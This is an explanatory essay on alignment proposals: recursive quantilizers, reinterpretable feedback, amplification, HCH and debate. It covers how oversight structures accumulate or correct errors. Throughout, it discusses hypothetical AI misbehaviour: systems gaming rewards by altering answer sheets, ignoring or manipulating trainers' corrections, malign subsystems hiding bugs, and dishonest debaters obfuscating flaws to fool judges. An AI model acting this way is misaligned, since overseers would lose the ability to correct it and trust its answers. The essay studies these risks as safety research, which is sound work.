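Suppose a school's system is considering a new reading scheme. Evidence from other schools suggests a 20% chance that the scheme is harmful. A head teacher wrongly labels it harmful. Later, a trial produces results 18 times as likely if the scheme is good as if it is harmful. Finally, the system learns that she labelled the scheme just before lunch, when she calls everything harmful.

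The table shows the probability of harm after each event, depending on how the system treats the label.

| Treatment of the label | After the label | After the trial | After learning about lunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Jeffrey update to 90% | 90% | 33% | 33% |
| Virtual evidence of 9 to 1 | 69% | 11% | 11% |
| Reinterpretable, at first 9 to 1 | 69% | 11% | 1.4% |

A system that treats the label as certain can never recover from the mistake. A Jeffrey update, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, instead moves the probability of a statement A to a stated value c. The system's other beliefs change to match:

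P_new(B) = c × P(B | A) + (1 − c) × P(B | not A)

For example, if the system assigns complaints from parents a probability of 50% when a scheme is harmful and 10% when it is not, raising the probability of harm to 90% raises the overall probability of complaints to 46%. The trial can still reverse the system's conclusion, since it turns odds of 9 to 1 in favour of harm into 9 to 18.

Demski objects that somebody has to choose the right value for c. The head teacher's 90% replaces the earlier 20%, so the evidence from other schools no longer affects the probability of harm. If a second teacher independently says 90% too, the probability stays at 90%, although two opinions should count for more than one.

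Virtual evidence avoids this by specifying only the direction and strength of the evidence. Here the label is treated as nine times as likely if the scheme is harmful as if it is good. The original odds of harm, 1 to 4, become 9 to 4, or 69%, and a second independent label of the same strength would raise this to 95%. The order of the labels doesn't matter because the system only multiplies the odds.

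Neither method lets the system use what it learns about lunch. Before the label, the time of day was irrelevant to whether the scheme was harmful, and both updates change the probability of harm without connecting it to the time of day. To make that connection, the system needs hypotheses about how the head teacher produces her labels. Once it knows that she would have written "harmful" whether or not the scheme was harmful, the label's strength falls from 9:1 to 1:1. The evidence from the other schools and the trial then gives odds of harm of 1:72, or a probability of 1.4%. The system can also discount every other label she wrote just before lunch.

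Demski wants reinterpretable feedback to cover more than errors. People who call something "weird" may mean that it is unusual or that it is bad, and people who say they don't understand often mean that they don't approve. The system should also keep the useful information in a label after it stops using the label's categories, for example if it decides that "fruit" and "vegetable" are not useful groups.

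A system that learns what people mean from what they say seems to have no fixed loss function to learn from, because any correction is more feedback that it has to interpret. Jérémy and his co-reviewers therefore think this proposal restates the specification problem rather than solving it. The lunch example supports them, since the system could correct the label only because it had a reliable source of information about the head teacher's habits.

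### Tracing a bad plan back to its source

Ruling out bad hypotheses one at a time teaches a system very little. Suppose it considers four programs equally likely, and two of them begin with the same malicious code. If people rule out one of those two, the probability of each remaining program, including the malicious one they missed, rises from 25% to 33%. Demski points out that this happens even in Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers all possible programs.

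In the UTAA model, when people object to a UTAA, the system can also lower its belief in the starting distributions that lead to that UTAA being selected. Demski gives no formula, but one simple rule is to multiply the belief in each starting distribution by the probability that a draw from its final distribution is *not* the UTAA people objected to.

Suppose the system considers two starting distributions, A and B, equally likely. A has a 20% chance of leading to a UTAA that alters the answer sheets, and B has a 2% chance. If people object to this UTAA, the rule multiplies the belief in A by 0.8 and the belief in B by 0.98, so A's probability falls from 50% to 45% after normalization. Five objections of the same strength, each to a different bad UTAA, would reduce it to 27%. Starting distributions full of UTAAs that favour cheating lose support in this way, even if nobody has examined those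 UTAAs.

Other feedback can follow the same route once someone has translated it into a judgement about UTAAs:

- If people reject a plan, the system updates against every UTAA that contains it.
- If they supply records of human behaviour, the system checks how well each UTAA's safe distribution fits the records.
- If they comment on how to choose safe distributions, it checks how each UTAA's value function scores the safe distributions of others.
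- If they object to a method of reasoning, they can teach value functions to inspect the code of other UTAAs and give suspicious code a low score.

But the translation is permanent. If the head teacher's label has already lowered the system's belief in a starting distribution, UTAAs may later learn that the labels she gives before lunch are unreliable, but this does not undo the update. They can use what they learned only to interpret other data that people give them. Demski considers this the model's most significant problem, because the system's improved understanding of feedback does not directly change how it learns from feedback.

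### The top level that nobody selected

Whole-process feedback fails at the start of the tree. Suppose malign UTAAs in starting distribution A select successors with subtle bugs and disappear before the final level, as in the previous section. If people object to one of the original UTAAs, A's final distribution has no chance of producing it, so the rule multiplies the belief in A by one and leaves it unchanged. An objection to the successors would count against A, but people would first have to notice the bugs.

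People could examine the starting distributions and penalize the malign UTAAs there, but this removes only the ones they recognize. Since no quantilizer selected those UTAAs, the system has no pattern of selection to learn from, and the feedback does not generalize.

The only solution Demski found was to have the system hold beliefs about stationary distributions directly, as if every starting distribution were already stationary. A malign UTAA present at the start would then be present at every level, and feedback against it would also count against the UTAAs that help to select it. This is difficult because the system would have to find the stationary distributions without running the tree, which may contain malign code. Giving such code a very low probability doesn't protect the system if it still has to run the code and the code can exploit a weakness in the computer.

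One commenter suggested that a person could give the process-level feedback with help from an earlier version of the model. Developers would train the model on this feedback and to imitate the person's oversight, so that it learned to do the overseeing itself instead of leaving it to a separate top level. Demski agreed that this could achieve a version of what he wanted, but he was looking for a formal theory with limits on how badly the learner can do.

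### Tracing a judgement about learning

The later model, in *Recursive Quantilizers II*, lets V₀ evaluate question-answering systems (QASs) before they select anything. It also replaces the permanent translation with a shared dataset that the value functions at every stage can use. V₀ might use only explicit labels, while the value functions that QASs propose should also learn to use ordinary comments and context.

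Suppose an inspector examines a QAS's method for learning what teachers value. It gives hurried remarks as much weight as considered ones, and she labels it "bad". A judgement about a plan would be at the first level and a judgement about values at the second. Hers is about how to learn values, so it is at the third. In the comments on the post, Demski explained how such a judgement could affect every other level:

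1. The label joins the dataset. V₀ uses it to score the next generation of QASs and marks down those that would approve of the method.
2. Each QAS has to answer questions at all levels with one compact program or network, so whatever causes the mistake at the third level probably causes mistakes at others. Selecting against it improves those levels too.
3. The label also serves as an example of good judging. Producing it is a fourth-level skill, and V₀ favours QASs that would have given the same label.
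4. The fifth level should approve of judges with that skill, the sixth should approve of fifth levels that do so, and so on.

V₀ also favours QASs whose value functions resemble it, which is meant to preserve these effects as amplification continues. People can add feedback against QASs that fail to penalize a bad method, and against QASs that fail to penalize *those* QASs.

Demski wrote this explanation for Rohin Shah, who had taken a level of reasoning to be a depth in the tree of quantilizers. Every QAS has to make judgements at every level of reasoning, whatever its depth in the tree, so feedback on one level isn't confined to the QASs at one depth. The second step is the weak point, because a large network could memorize the inspector's label as a special case without changing anything else.

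### Listening and reinterpreting

*Recursive Quantilizers II* keeps the nine criteria with slight revisions and adds two that clarify reinterpretable feedback. "Robust listening" means the system never reaches a state in which it entirely ignores people, so they can correct it if it goes wrong. "Arbitrary reinterpretation" means it can completely revise how it interprets their feedback.

These aims conflict. A system with a flexible enough theory of inspectors could decide that an inspector who tells it to stop altering answer sheets is only testing its determination. A rule that always forbids such conclusions would also stop the system from setting aside the label the head teacher wrote before lunch.

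Demski uses literal and flexible interpretations of feedback at different stages. In the first quantilization, V₀ interprets all the feedback literally, which excludes QASs that behave in ways people have explicitly condemned. The remaining QASs then interpret the same feedback more flexibly. However, V₀ also treats the head teacher's mistaken label as correct, so it may exclude the QASs that would have interpreted her feedback best. Uncertain feedback reduces this risk because a label with limited strength can lower a QAS's score without ruling it out.

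This arrangement works only for feedback that people give before the first round. A partly trained system may be sure that their later corrections are mistaken. Demski expects a system with very little human input to produce nonsense when amplified. A system with a moderate amount might become highly capable but malign. He hopes that amplifying a system with enough input leads to one that accepts correction. Nobody knows how much is enough, or how far developers can amplify a system before new feedback stops working.

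He therefore proposes restarting:

1. V₀ reads all the feedback so far, literally, and helps to produce the first learned distribution of QASs, D₁.
2. QASs from D₁ reinterpret all of that feedback and help to select D₂.
3. The rounds continue until the result is stable, or until the developers are no longer confident that it is safe to go on.
4. People use the resulting system and add feedback about its mistakes. The developers then discard the trained distributions and return to step 1.

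Shah doubted that any system could use early feedback to interpret later feedback better unless the order of feedback mattered, in which case bad early feedback could lock in a bad way of interpreting everything that follows. Demski replied that each restart uses all the feedback at once to produce D₁, so no item gains extra influence by arriving first. The interpretation still improves from D₁ to D₂ and beyond.

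Shah still thought that the first few pieces of feedback would determine D₁, and he and Demski ended the discussion without finding the source of their disagreement. As Demski describes the restarts, the order in which feedback arrives makes no difference. But a related worry remains, because if V₀'s literal reading of the whole dataset is badly wrong, every restart will begin with the same error.

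Restarting also takes a lot of computation. In the earlier example, twenty rounds took 200,000 quantilizations, so a fresh start every week for a year would take 10.4 million. Demski considers constant restarts impractical and offers them as an ideal to approximate. One possibility is to train the system to aim for the result it would have reached if it had started with everything it now knows. People would have to teach it this aim early, before it could learn to ignore them.

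### Feedback that people cannot give

Shah's first concern had been that people are poor at thinking about high meta-levels, where they often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. Demski agreed that people have to provide significant information about several levels, but said he wanted to handle feedback at any level without requiring it at every level. Shah then asked what this ability was for if the feedback never came, and whether Demski would accept the same system with only five levels if people could say nothing useful at level six or above.

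Demski said that this depended on why people failed. If they could not keep so many levels in mind, the system should work out what they would say with better memories, to the extent that they would trust people with better memories to reason well. It could also cautiously assume that people usually approve of their habitual ways of reasoning, which would make their behaviour at one level evidence of what they would endorse at the next. It would have to learn the exceptions, such as bad habits. Some feedback, such as a warning about manipulating people, needs no extrapolation because it applies at every level.

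Shah eventually agreed that replacing the general aim with a fixed number of levels would be a mistake, and his remaining doubts were about the implementation. Jérémy and his co-reviewers add that a single learner can cover every level only if all the levels together contain a finite amount of useful information. If each higher level contained something important and new, extrapolation from the lower ones would always miss it.

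### Whether simpler training is enough

Shah also questioned whether people need such an elaborate scheme. A simple and partly wrong training method can produce a model that understands people better than the method does. He gave the example of Boltzmann rationality, a standard assumption in learning from human preferences. It treats people as more likely to choose better options but still capable of choosing worse ones:

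P(option) ∝ e^(β × value)

A higher β means fewer mistakes. Developers could use this rule to train a language model to interpret instructions sensibly, and the model might then apply that skill at every level.

Demski accepted that the rule works fairly well for current systems, but he expected it to fail with much more capable ones. If 70% of people choose option A and 30% choose option B, the rule implies that A is better for any positive β, even if the question is a puzzle that most people get wrong. More data would only make the system more confident that A is better. Simple comparisons also don't account for errors that people know they make, such as judging more harshly before lunch. Demski's objection applies to a system that keeps using the rule, whereas Shah was relying on the trained model to learn something better than the rule used to train it.

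This stemmed from a disagreement about what a solution has to achieve. Demski wanted a method that would work for systems of any capability. Shah thought such a method was becoming less plausible, and that developers could manage without one if they could notice when a method stopped working and repair it. For instance, an AI system could act only in situations on an approved list and otherwise follow a safe default. Developers could extend the list as they gained confidence.

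Demski argued that even a system slightly more capable than any human could be dangerous if its values were somewhat wrong, since it might quietly steer alignment research or gain great influence. Shah replied that developers would inspect its reasoning, test it in hypothetical situations and use earlier versions to examine later ones. He thought any bad optimization that escaped these checks would probably have little effect. Demski responded that the checks would work only if developers knew how capable the system really was. He pointed to GPT-3, a language model that can imitate many people and so may be more capable than it appears when imitating one of them.

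Demski also conceded that his scheme might need so much competence at the start that developers would already have to know how to align a superhuman system, and so would not need the scheme. Shah's gradual approach could supply a better starting point, and he thought recursive quantilization might then be useful as one stage among several.

### Feedback as an attempt to communicate

In a comment on *Learning Normativity*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed starting with the fact that people choose their words to be understood. He developed the idea in *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* (2020). In his example, Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and she wants Bob to know which, but she can send only one of three messages.

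| Message | Bob's literal reading | Bob's reading if Alice chose the best message |
|---|---|---|
| "My object is round" | Red circle | Red circle |
| "My object is red" | Triangle or circle, 50% each | Red triangle |
| "This is not a pipe" | Each object, 33% | Blue square |

If Alice had the circle, she would have called it round, so "red" must mean the triangle. Neither of the other messages is true of the square, which leaves "This is not a pipe". Wentworth writes this reasoning as a series of updates. P₀(X | "M") is the probability of object X when Bob takes message M literally. Each further reading is

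Pₖ₊₁(X | "M") ∝ P("M" maximizes Pₖ(X | "M") | X) × P₀(X | "M")

The first update produces the right-hand column, and a second changes nothing. As in recursive quantilization, an infinite series of levels (what Bob thinks Alice thinks Bob thinks, and so on) settles at a fixed point. Several fixed points are again possible, because Alice and Bob could agree on other codes that respect the literal meanings. Starting from the literal reading selects one, much as V₀'s literal reading is meant to do in Demski's model.

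To apply this to people, Wentworth replaces the perfect communicator with a rough model of a human. The human's values replace Alice's object, and the messages include the training data and even the system's source code. The system could then recognise that the programmers did not intend a bug. It could also discount the head teacher's label if its model of her included hunger. If the starting code and human model are close enough to right, the system should correct their remaining errors. If they are not, the system has no fixed assumptions to rely on, because everything is open to reinterpretation.

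Wentworth claimed little for the idea beyond this tolerance for error. He said that it solves almost none of the core problems of alignment, since developers still need a good enough model of a human and a way to direct the system towards human values. Demski objected that the idea builds in a particular theory of communication, which the system may never get beyond. He would rather first build a system that can learn at all levels and then teach it how people communicate. Wentworth largely agreed and said that there was essentially no theory to show that a system could outgrow its first model of communication. Demski admitted that his own UTAA model did not represent feedback as communication.

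### Complete feedback

Demski stood by his criteria in his exchange with Shah, though he thought he had poorly explained why they belonged together. *Complete Feedback*, later in Demski's sequence, returns to the criteria using logical induction instead of quantilizers. Logical induction works like a betting market in which programs called traders bet on statements, the prices serve as probabilities, and traders that bet well gain influence.

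Feedback is complete if the trainer can add any trader to this market. The trainer can then bet on any statement, including statements about how to reason, and can cancel another trader's influence by making the opposite bets. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives only partial feedback because people supply rewards but cannot comment on the system's explanation of them. Suppose a school rewards a system for higher reading scores. The explanations "the reward is for better reading" and "the reward is for whatever is on the answer sheets" may fit all the past rewards equally well. With complete feedback, the trainer can reject the second explanation directly.

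This preserves process-level feedback and takes whole-process feedback further, since feedback can correct any hypothesis. Demski also requires the system to learn when feedback is legitimate. It accepts all the feedback it has already received, but it need not trust feedback it expects to get by manipulating people. This reduces its incentive to manipulate them, but brings back the conflict between listening to feedback and reinterpreting it. A system that wrongly judged its trainers' future corrections to be illegitimate might change itself to ignore them. Demski leaves open how to prevent this without giving the system a reason to manipulate its trainers. He presents complete feedback as necessary for safety in some sense, but not sufficient, because trainers still have to recognise the hypotheses they should reject.

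The latest post in the sequence extends Demski's treatment of uncertain feedback. In the betting market, a trader with unlimited money can force a price to 0 or 1, which amounts to certain evidence. A trader with limited money can only push the price in one direction, as virtual evidence does, and other traders can push it back. Demski uses "judgement" for anything that can be both a prediction and evidence about other predictions. The head teacher's label would be a judgement in this sense, because it would count against the reading scheme and the trial results would count against the label.

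## How errors grow or are corrected across levels

In Demski's betting market, one judgement can counteract another. In any structure of overseers, a mistake does much more harm if the next level builds on it than if the next level can counteract it.

### Faults that spread and faults that cancel

Suppose that any fault spoils the result, as a wrong subtotal spoils a multiplication, and that each node adds a fault 1% of the time, independently of the others. A structure with N nodes then succeeds with probability 0.99ᴺ. A chain of ten nodes fails about 9.6% of the time. A ten-level tree with two branches at each node has 1,023 nodes and fails more than 99.99% of the time. To keep the overall failure rate at 10%, each node could add a fault only about once in 95 attempts in the chain and once in 9,700 in the tree.

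If each node takes the majority of three answers to the same question, and each answer is independently wrong with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. For a starting error rate of 10%, the table shows how much the result depends on where the errors come from.

| Source of errors | Start | After 1 level | After 2 levels | After 3 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs | 10% | 2.8% | 0.23% | 0.0016% |
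| Independent inputs, and each node adds a fault of its own 1% of the time | 10% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| A 2% chance that all inputs share a fault, with the rest independent | 10% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| All inputs err together | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The first row is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. According to *Borrowed Judgment*, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of judges grows, provided that each judge is right more than half the time and the judges are independent. If each input is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, so voting increases the error rate. Adding levels also cannot bring the error rate below the share of faults common to all the inputs.

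It is hard to make AI overseers independent of one another. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that models with the same training history have the same gaps in their reasoning, so when they agree, they may all be wrong in the same way.

Each node in a chain has only one input, so it cannot take a majority vote, but it can still correct errors. If each node corrects 90% of the errors it inherits and introduces a new one 1% of the time, the error rate settles at about 1.1%, however long the chain is. In a tree, extra inputs help only if the nodes use them to check one another. If the inputs have different jobs, each one adds another possible source of error.

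### The risk bound under repeated quantilization

In Demski's tree, a quantilizer takes its value function from the judge and its safe distribution from the proposer. Because these inputs serve different purposes, neither can outvote the other.

A single quantilizer's risk of catastrophe is at most c/q. With q = 10% and c = one in a million, this is one in 100,000. If the next round uses the first round's output distribution as its safe distribution, its c can be as high as one in 100,000, so its bound is one in 10,000. After n rounds the bound is c/qⁿ, which reaches 100% after six rounds and no longer limits the risk. Demski raises this objection in *Recursive Quantilizers II*.

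The risk grows tenfold in every round only if every value function ranks the catastrophic candidates at the top, so losing the bound does not make a catastrophe likely. But a single quantilizer was appealing because its bound held even in that worst case.

The calculation also ignores that each proposer in the revised model supplies a fresh safe distribution. If all of these were as safe as the one people supplied at the start, each quantilization would have a risk of at most one in 100,000, and the risks would add instead of multiplying. A ten-level tree with two branches at each node contains 1,023 quantilizations, so its total risk would be at most about 1%. At 17 levels there are 131,071 quantilizations, so this bound also fails because it exceeds 100%.

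Demski sketches how a better bound might work. Each round is very likely to improve the value functions and safe distributions that the next round will use. Better value functions can recognise catastrophes that the previous round could only hedge against by not optimizing too hard. Each round is then much less risky than the one before, and the risks can add up to something negligible even over infinitely many rounds. For example, if each round's risk is at most half the previous one's, the total stays below twice the first:

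1/100,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2/100,000

Proving this would require showing that improvement is overwhelmingly likely in every round, and that it reduces the chance of catastrophe enough. With q fixed, halving the bound means halving c. If c starts at one in a million and halves each round, then by the eleventh round fewer than one in a billion candidates in the safe distributions could be catastrophic. Demski says it isn't clear how to argue that better value functions and safe distributions would have such a large effect.

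Even this would not be enough for the full tree, because about half the quantilizers in a two-branch tree are at the first level, where nothing has improved yet. In a ten-level tree, halving the risk at each successive level lowers the total bound only from 1.02% to 0.68%. A proof for the tree would therefore also have to show that later levels remove the mistakes of earlier ones.

### Value drift and the basin of attraction

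Demski doubts that errors would be corrected across levels. Suppose an early quantilizer happens to select a question-answering system (QAS) with a poor value function. That QAS becomes the judge for another quantilizer, which selects another bad QAS, which then serves as a judge or proposer in turn. He sees nothing in the scheme that would correct this, because the output will be poor if either the judge or the proposer is poor enough. This also undermines an assumption behind quantilization, that random choices from a suitable distribution may be mediocre but are rarely catastrophic, because a mediocre value function can lead to catastrophe in a recursive system.

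The scheme could still work inside what Demski calls a basin of attraction. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a small push, but not after a push over the rim. Similarly, a system can recover from random errors if its safe distributions always contain enough good candidates and its value functions contain enough of the right principles to correct particular mistakes. The output of each quantilization then has to be better than its inputs.

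A simple model, which is not Demski's, locates the rim. Let b be the share of poor QASs at one level. Two good inputs always produce a good QAS and two poor ones a poor QAS. If only one input is poor, the result is poor with probability r. The share at the next level is

b² + 2rb(1 − b)

The share of poor QASs falls from one level to the next if r is below 50% and rises if r is above 50%. With r = 25%, a 10% share falls to 5.5% and then 2.9%. With r = 75%, it rises to 14.5% and then 20.7%. For errors to shrink, a good judge has to make up for a poor proposer, or a good proposer for a poor judge, more than half the time. A good judge might do this by ranking the few good candidates in a poor proposal first. A good proposer is less likely to rescue a poor judge, who may rank the proposer's worst candidates highest.

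The model leaves out new errors and flaws that a judge and proposer may have in common. If each quantilization also has a 1% chance of selecting a poor QAS by accident, the share with r = 25% settles at about 2% instead of falling to zero.

Demski's second argument concerns the first safe distribution. To stay in the intended basin, the system must find a QAS that fits people's data very well, including a value function at least as good as the one they supplied. But there should be many other equally consistent value systems with basins of similar size, and a QAS that leads to one of these would be a catastrophe. Suppose that one QAS in a billion leads to the intended basin, and that for each of these a thousand others lead elsewhere. Then c is about one in a million. To pick out the good ones, q has to be about one in a billion, so the limit on the probability of catastrophe, c/q, is 1,000,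 which is useless. The safe distribution would have to exclude nearly all of the wrong basins before any quantilizing began, so Demski concludes that it would provide most of the safety.

### Staying close, improving and stopping

A comment below *Recursive Quantilizers II* proposes several repairs, including sampling small changes to the current QAS instead of drawing QASs from a huge space of random neural networks. Quantilizers would then only have to improve an aligned system, not find one. This would replace the assumption that good QASs greatly outnumber harmful ones with the weaker assumption that few small changes to an aligned QAS are catastrophic.

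This requires a measure of closeness under which close systems are safe. Distance between the parameters of two neural networks is inadequate if a small change to them could reverse the value function. Comparing the networks' answers is better, although it makes close systems harder to sample. But a single changed answer can also be disastrous later. For example, a QAS might keep its own values but propose a value function that prefers successors with the opposite values. The commenter therefore suggests also comparing the answers of the QASs that each system would select, then those of their successors, and so on. Each added comparison makes a hidden reversal less likely but sampling more difficult. The starting QAS must also have the same form as the later ones, such as a large neural network, though people would find it easier to write the first value function and proposals as ordinary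 code.

The next repair turns Demski's condition for staying in the basin into a test. Every new QAS must be better than the last, perhaps on several dimensions at once: its answers to example questions, the safety of its reasoning, its safe distributions and its value functions. If the system cannot find a candidate that safely beats the current QAS and all the earlier ones, it stops.

When the tests are strict, a candidate that passes all of them may be very rare, like a QAS that is expert in three subjects at once. The process is then more likely to stop early, or it needs a smaller q, which weakens the bound the tests are meant to protect.

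The commenter also suggests requiring each new QAS to have a much lower chance of catastrophe, perhaps half that of its predecessor, but warns that half might not be the right figure because the accumulated risk has not been worked out. Halving would satisfy the sum in the better bound if the risk estimates were correct. However, the estimates come from earlier QASs, and a single bad estimate could be the catastrophe. The proposal therefore relies on the first QAS's judgement of risk in place of a proof.

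### Reliability amplification

Human amplification has the same problem. Suppose an answer relies on ten calls to a model, and each call fails 1% of the time. If any failure spoils the answer, the answer fails almost 10% of the time. After a few rounds of training on such answers, failure becomes nearly certain. In 2016 Christiano proposed countering this with reliability amplification, which uses several copies of an agent that usually works to build one that works more reliably.

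His basic version draws three agents from a distribution in which each has a small probability ε of being malicious. The three discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If two or more agents are malicious, the vote may fail, but the probability of this is only about 3ε². The probability that exactly one of the three is malicious is about 3ε. Picking a proposal at random in that case would choose the malicious one a third of the time, so the overall failure rate would be about ε, no better than using a single agent. The scheme therefore depends on whether the two good agents can recognise each other's proposals more often than chance.

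Ordinary computers can correct errors by running a calculation three times and taking a majority vote. This works because a calculation has one right answer, but a decision may have many. Christiano gives the example of agents that pick at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If the agents with good answers cannot agree on one, voting cannot rule out the bad answer, and the failure rate stays at 1%.

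Long plans are harder still, because three good agents may propose different first steps that belong to different plans. Choosing one step makes the group depend on the agent that understands that plan, and if that agent later fails, the other two cannot continue. To avoid this, the agents would have to write a common plan that any of them could take over. Their abilities must also be similar, since two people arguing with a malicious superintelligence would probably lose. Criticising one another also leaves the agents less time for the task, so making the system more reliable makes it less capable.

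Christiano hopes that the two kinds of amplification together still bring a net gain. Suppose each answer relies on ten calls, any of which can spoil it, and each round takes the majority of three such answers. Assume the best case, in which good agents always agree.

| Failure rate at the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 13% |

Voting removes more errors than the extra calls introduce if the first human or model has an error rate below about 0.35%. At higher rates, errors accumulate despite the voting, so the scheme can help only if it starts with a reliable human or model.

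Random failures are less dangerous when overseers provide rewards instead of answers, as in recursive reward modelling. Christiano notes that an overseer failing 1% of the time changes the average reward by only 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent trained on that reward should still avoid seriously bad actions. This holds only if the overseer's failures do not depend on what the agent does, because otherwise the agent could learn to cause failures that raise its reward.

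### Security amplification

Voting also requires failures to be rare on every question. One reader objected to Christiano that some questions might make an agent fail almost every time, and combining several agents makes failure more likely on those questions.

Christiano treats this as a separate problem. In *universality and security amplification*, he imagines a person who is struck one day in a million by an urge to watch the world burn. A large group of such people can outvote the affected member. But if a clever argument convinced the person to sabotage the group, showing it to ten copies would produce ten saboteurs. Security amplification combines agents into a system for which such an input is harder to find. It addresses the errors that all inputs share in the table of majority votes.

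His proposed method, meta-execution, ensures that no agent sees the whole input. Suppose a person fails whenever they read a certain three-word phrase. In meta-execution, one copy of that person sees only the first word, another sees only the second, and a third is given pointers to the words and told that the words form a sentence. Together the copies can work out the meaning without any of them reading the phrase. They can also vary their own wording at random. An attacker who could once write the phrase directly now has to get the copies to produce it themselves, despite this randomness.

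To evaluate a persuasive falsehood, the copies would ask whether the conclusion follows from the premises, without reading the whole argument. An attacker might still find an argument that is convincing when read directly, when someone reviews the steps of the evaluation, and when someone reviews that review. Adding levels would not make such an argument much harder to find. Although people could still be wrong to accept it, Christiano was not sure that this should count as a flaw, because they would be accepting it for reasons they endorse at every level.

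Another commenter pointed out that protecting each copy does not protect the whole system. Since copies with pointers can carry out any computation, an attacker might supply an input that makes them run a harmful program step by step, while each copy does something harmless. Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that meta-execution cannot work on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible.

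### Redundancy and pointers in HCH

Defenders of HCH expect the people in it to correct errors by organising themselves well. In a forum discussion, one of them suggested that the person at the top should not divide a difficult question, because a bad division would be a single point of failure. That person could instead pass the question unchanged to a large research community, in which some teams try different approaches and others criticise the results. Pointers would let someone far down the tree ask the person who posed a subquestion what they meant. An ideal HCH could spend more than 99% of its effort on such precautions, because it need not be efficient.

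His opponent argued that redundancy cannot supply judgement that everyone lacks. A person who cannot tell a real expert from a prestigious fraud probably cannot tell who else could do it, so they would not know whose advice to trust. A question may also fail to express what the person at the top wanted, and only that person can notice. People could not learn to avoid these failures by watching the system work, because they would notice that the right questions were missing only if they already knew what those questions were.

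The defender replied that a carefully chosen team would probably think of the necessary precautions, though he could not be certain. He was less confident about trained approximations, which lack the resources for such elaborate structures. His doubt matters because developers would use an approximation in practice. The opponent's objection is strongest for errors at the top of the tree, since checking the lower levels cannot reveal that the top-level question was the wrong one.

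### Obfuscated arguments

An argument may be so obfuscated that no one can find its flaw, even when an opponent knows it is wrong. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that dishonest debaters could often build such arguments in tests with human judges and debaters. The researchers had no fix and believed the problem might limit both debate and iterated amplification.

For example, suppose a debater says that a certain 200-digit number is prime, but it is actually the product of two primes with about 100 digits each. The opponent knows the claim is false because a quick test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. However, the judge cannot follow the test. The dishonest debater then argues, in terms the judge can follow, that no number from 2 to 10¹⁰⁰ divides the 200-digit number. To support this, the debater splits the range into ten parts and says that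 none of them contains a factor.

The opponent has to point to the part where this is false, but does not know which part that is. A guess is right about one time in ten, and the debater can then split that part into ten again. The opponent guesses correctly at all three of the first three splits in only about one in a thousand debates. It takes about a hundred splits to reach a single number that the judge can test. The judge cannot solve the problem by rejecting every argument of this kind, because the same argument about a real prime would be correct and equally impossible to check.

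Amplification has the same difficulty. If ten copies each examine one part of the range, each can truthfully report that its part probably contains no factor. Each report is about 90% likely to be right. A person who treats the reports as independent will conclude that the number has a 35% chance of being prime, when the chance is zero. A complete HCH tree would find the factor by testing every number in the range, but no trained model could imitate a search of that size.

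*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why designers cannot simply ask for the complete argument. An AI system may reach an answer by a short computation whose steps people cannot judge. A version with steps that people can judge may be too long for the system ever to write out. Designers therefore use the short computation as a guide and have the debaters follow one path through the long version, which lets a dishonest debater hide an error on another path.

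### Prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate had already reduced the work an honest debater must do. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate to address obfuscation directly. A prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives a probability for each one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

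The estimator does not have to locate the mistake. In the example of the 200-digit number, it can give each part of the range a 90% chance of containing no factor. The prover must then show that one of these probabilities is too high or that one is too low, which it cannot do if it doesn't know where the factor is either. The prover, which chose the argument, is therefore at a disadvantage when neither side can find the mistake.

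Under the right conditions, an honest side can win with about as much computation as its opponent. The main condition is stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not change the conclusion. Splitting a range into 10¹⁰⁰ cases fails this condition, since a tiny error in one case reverses the answer. A prover whose number really is prime would therefore need a different proof. Without stability, the protocol may reject true claims whose only available arguments are unstable. This limits its usefulness more than its safety, because a dishonest prover should still gain nothing.

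That is a real advance if trained models behave as the theory assumes. The guarantee applies to players at an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy, and training may not get them there. One commenter thought the result should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up questions. Another pointed out that the practical value of debate depends on how much it costs to train models with it.

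### Limits on the errors that people accept

Most formal work on debate treats human judgements as correct by definition and tries to use as few as possible. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows the human to make mistakes. A person questions a language model about one fixed claim and checks some of its replies. The person rejects the claim if any check fails. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches a preset threshold.

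Let f be the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and h the lowest probability that the person performs a check correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

1 − h(1 − f)

The evidence starts at 1, and each pass divides it by this number. If the person accepts only when the evidence reaches 1/δ, the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, whatever strategy the model uses. The probability of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all the rounds needed, of the probabilities that the model replies adequately and that the person checks correctly.

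Suppose δ is 5%, h is 99% and the model always replies adequately when the claim is true. If each check exposes a false claim half the time, five passes are enough, and a true claim is accepted at least 95% of the time. If each check exposes a false claim only one time in ten, the person needs 29 passes, and the guarantee for true claims falls to 75%. Each further check makes accepting a false claim less likely, but it also gives a true claim another chance to be rejected, just as each node in a chain adds another chance of a fault.

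Dividing a review into small checks can still be worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking the product of two matrices. Someone who multiplies the matrices directly is right 93.8% of the time, which allows a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong product, above the 5% target. With the same total effort, five small randomized tests meet the targets for both accepting wrong products and rejecting correct ones. Each small test has to be about 99% reliable, so the advantage depends on the tests being much easier to carry out than the full multiplication. The difficulty figures are assumptions, not measurements of people.

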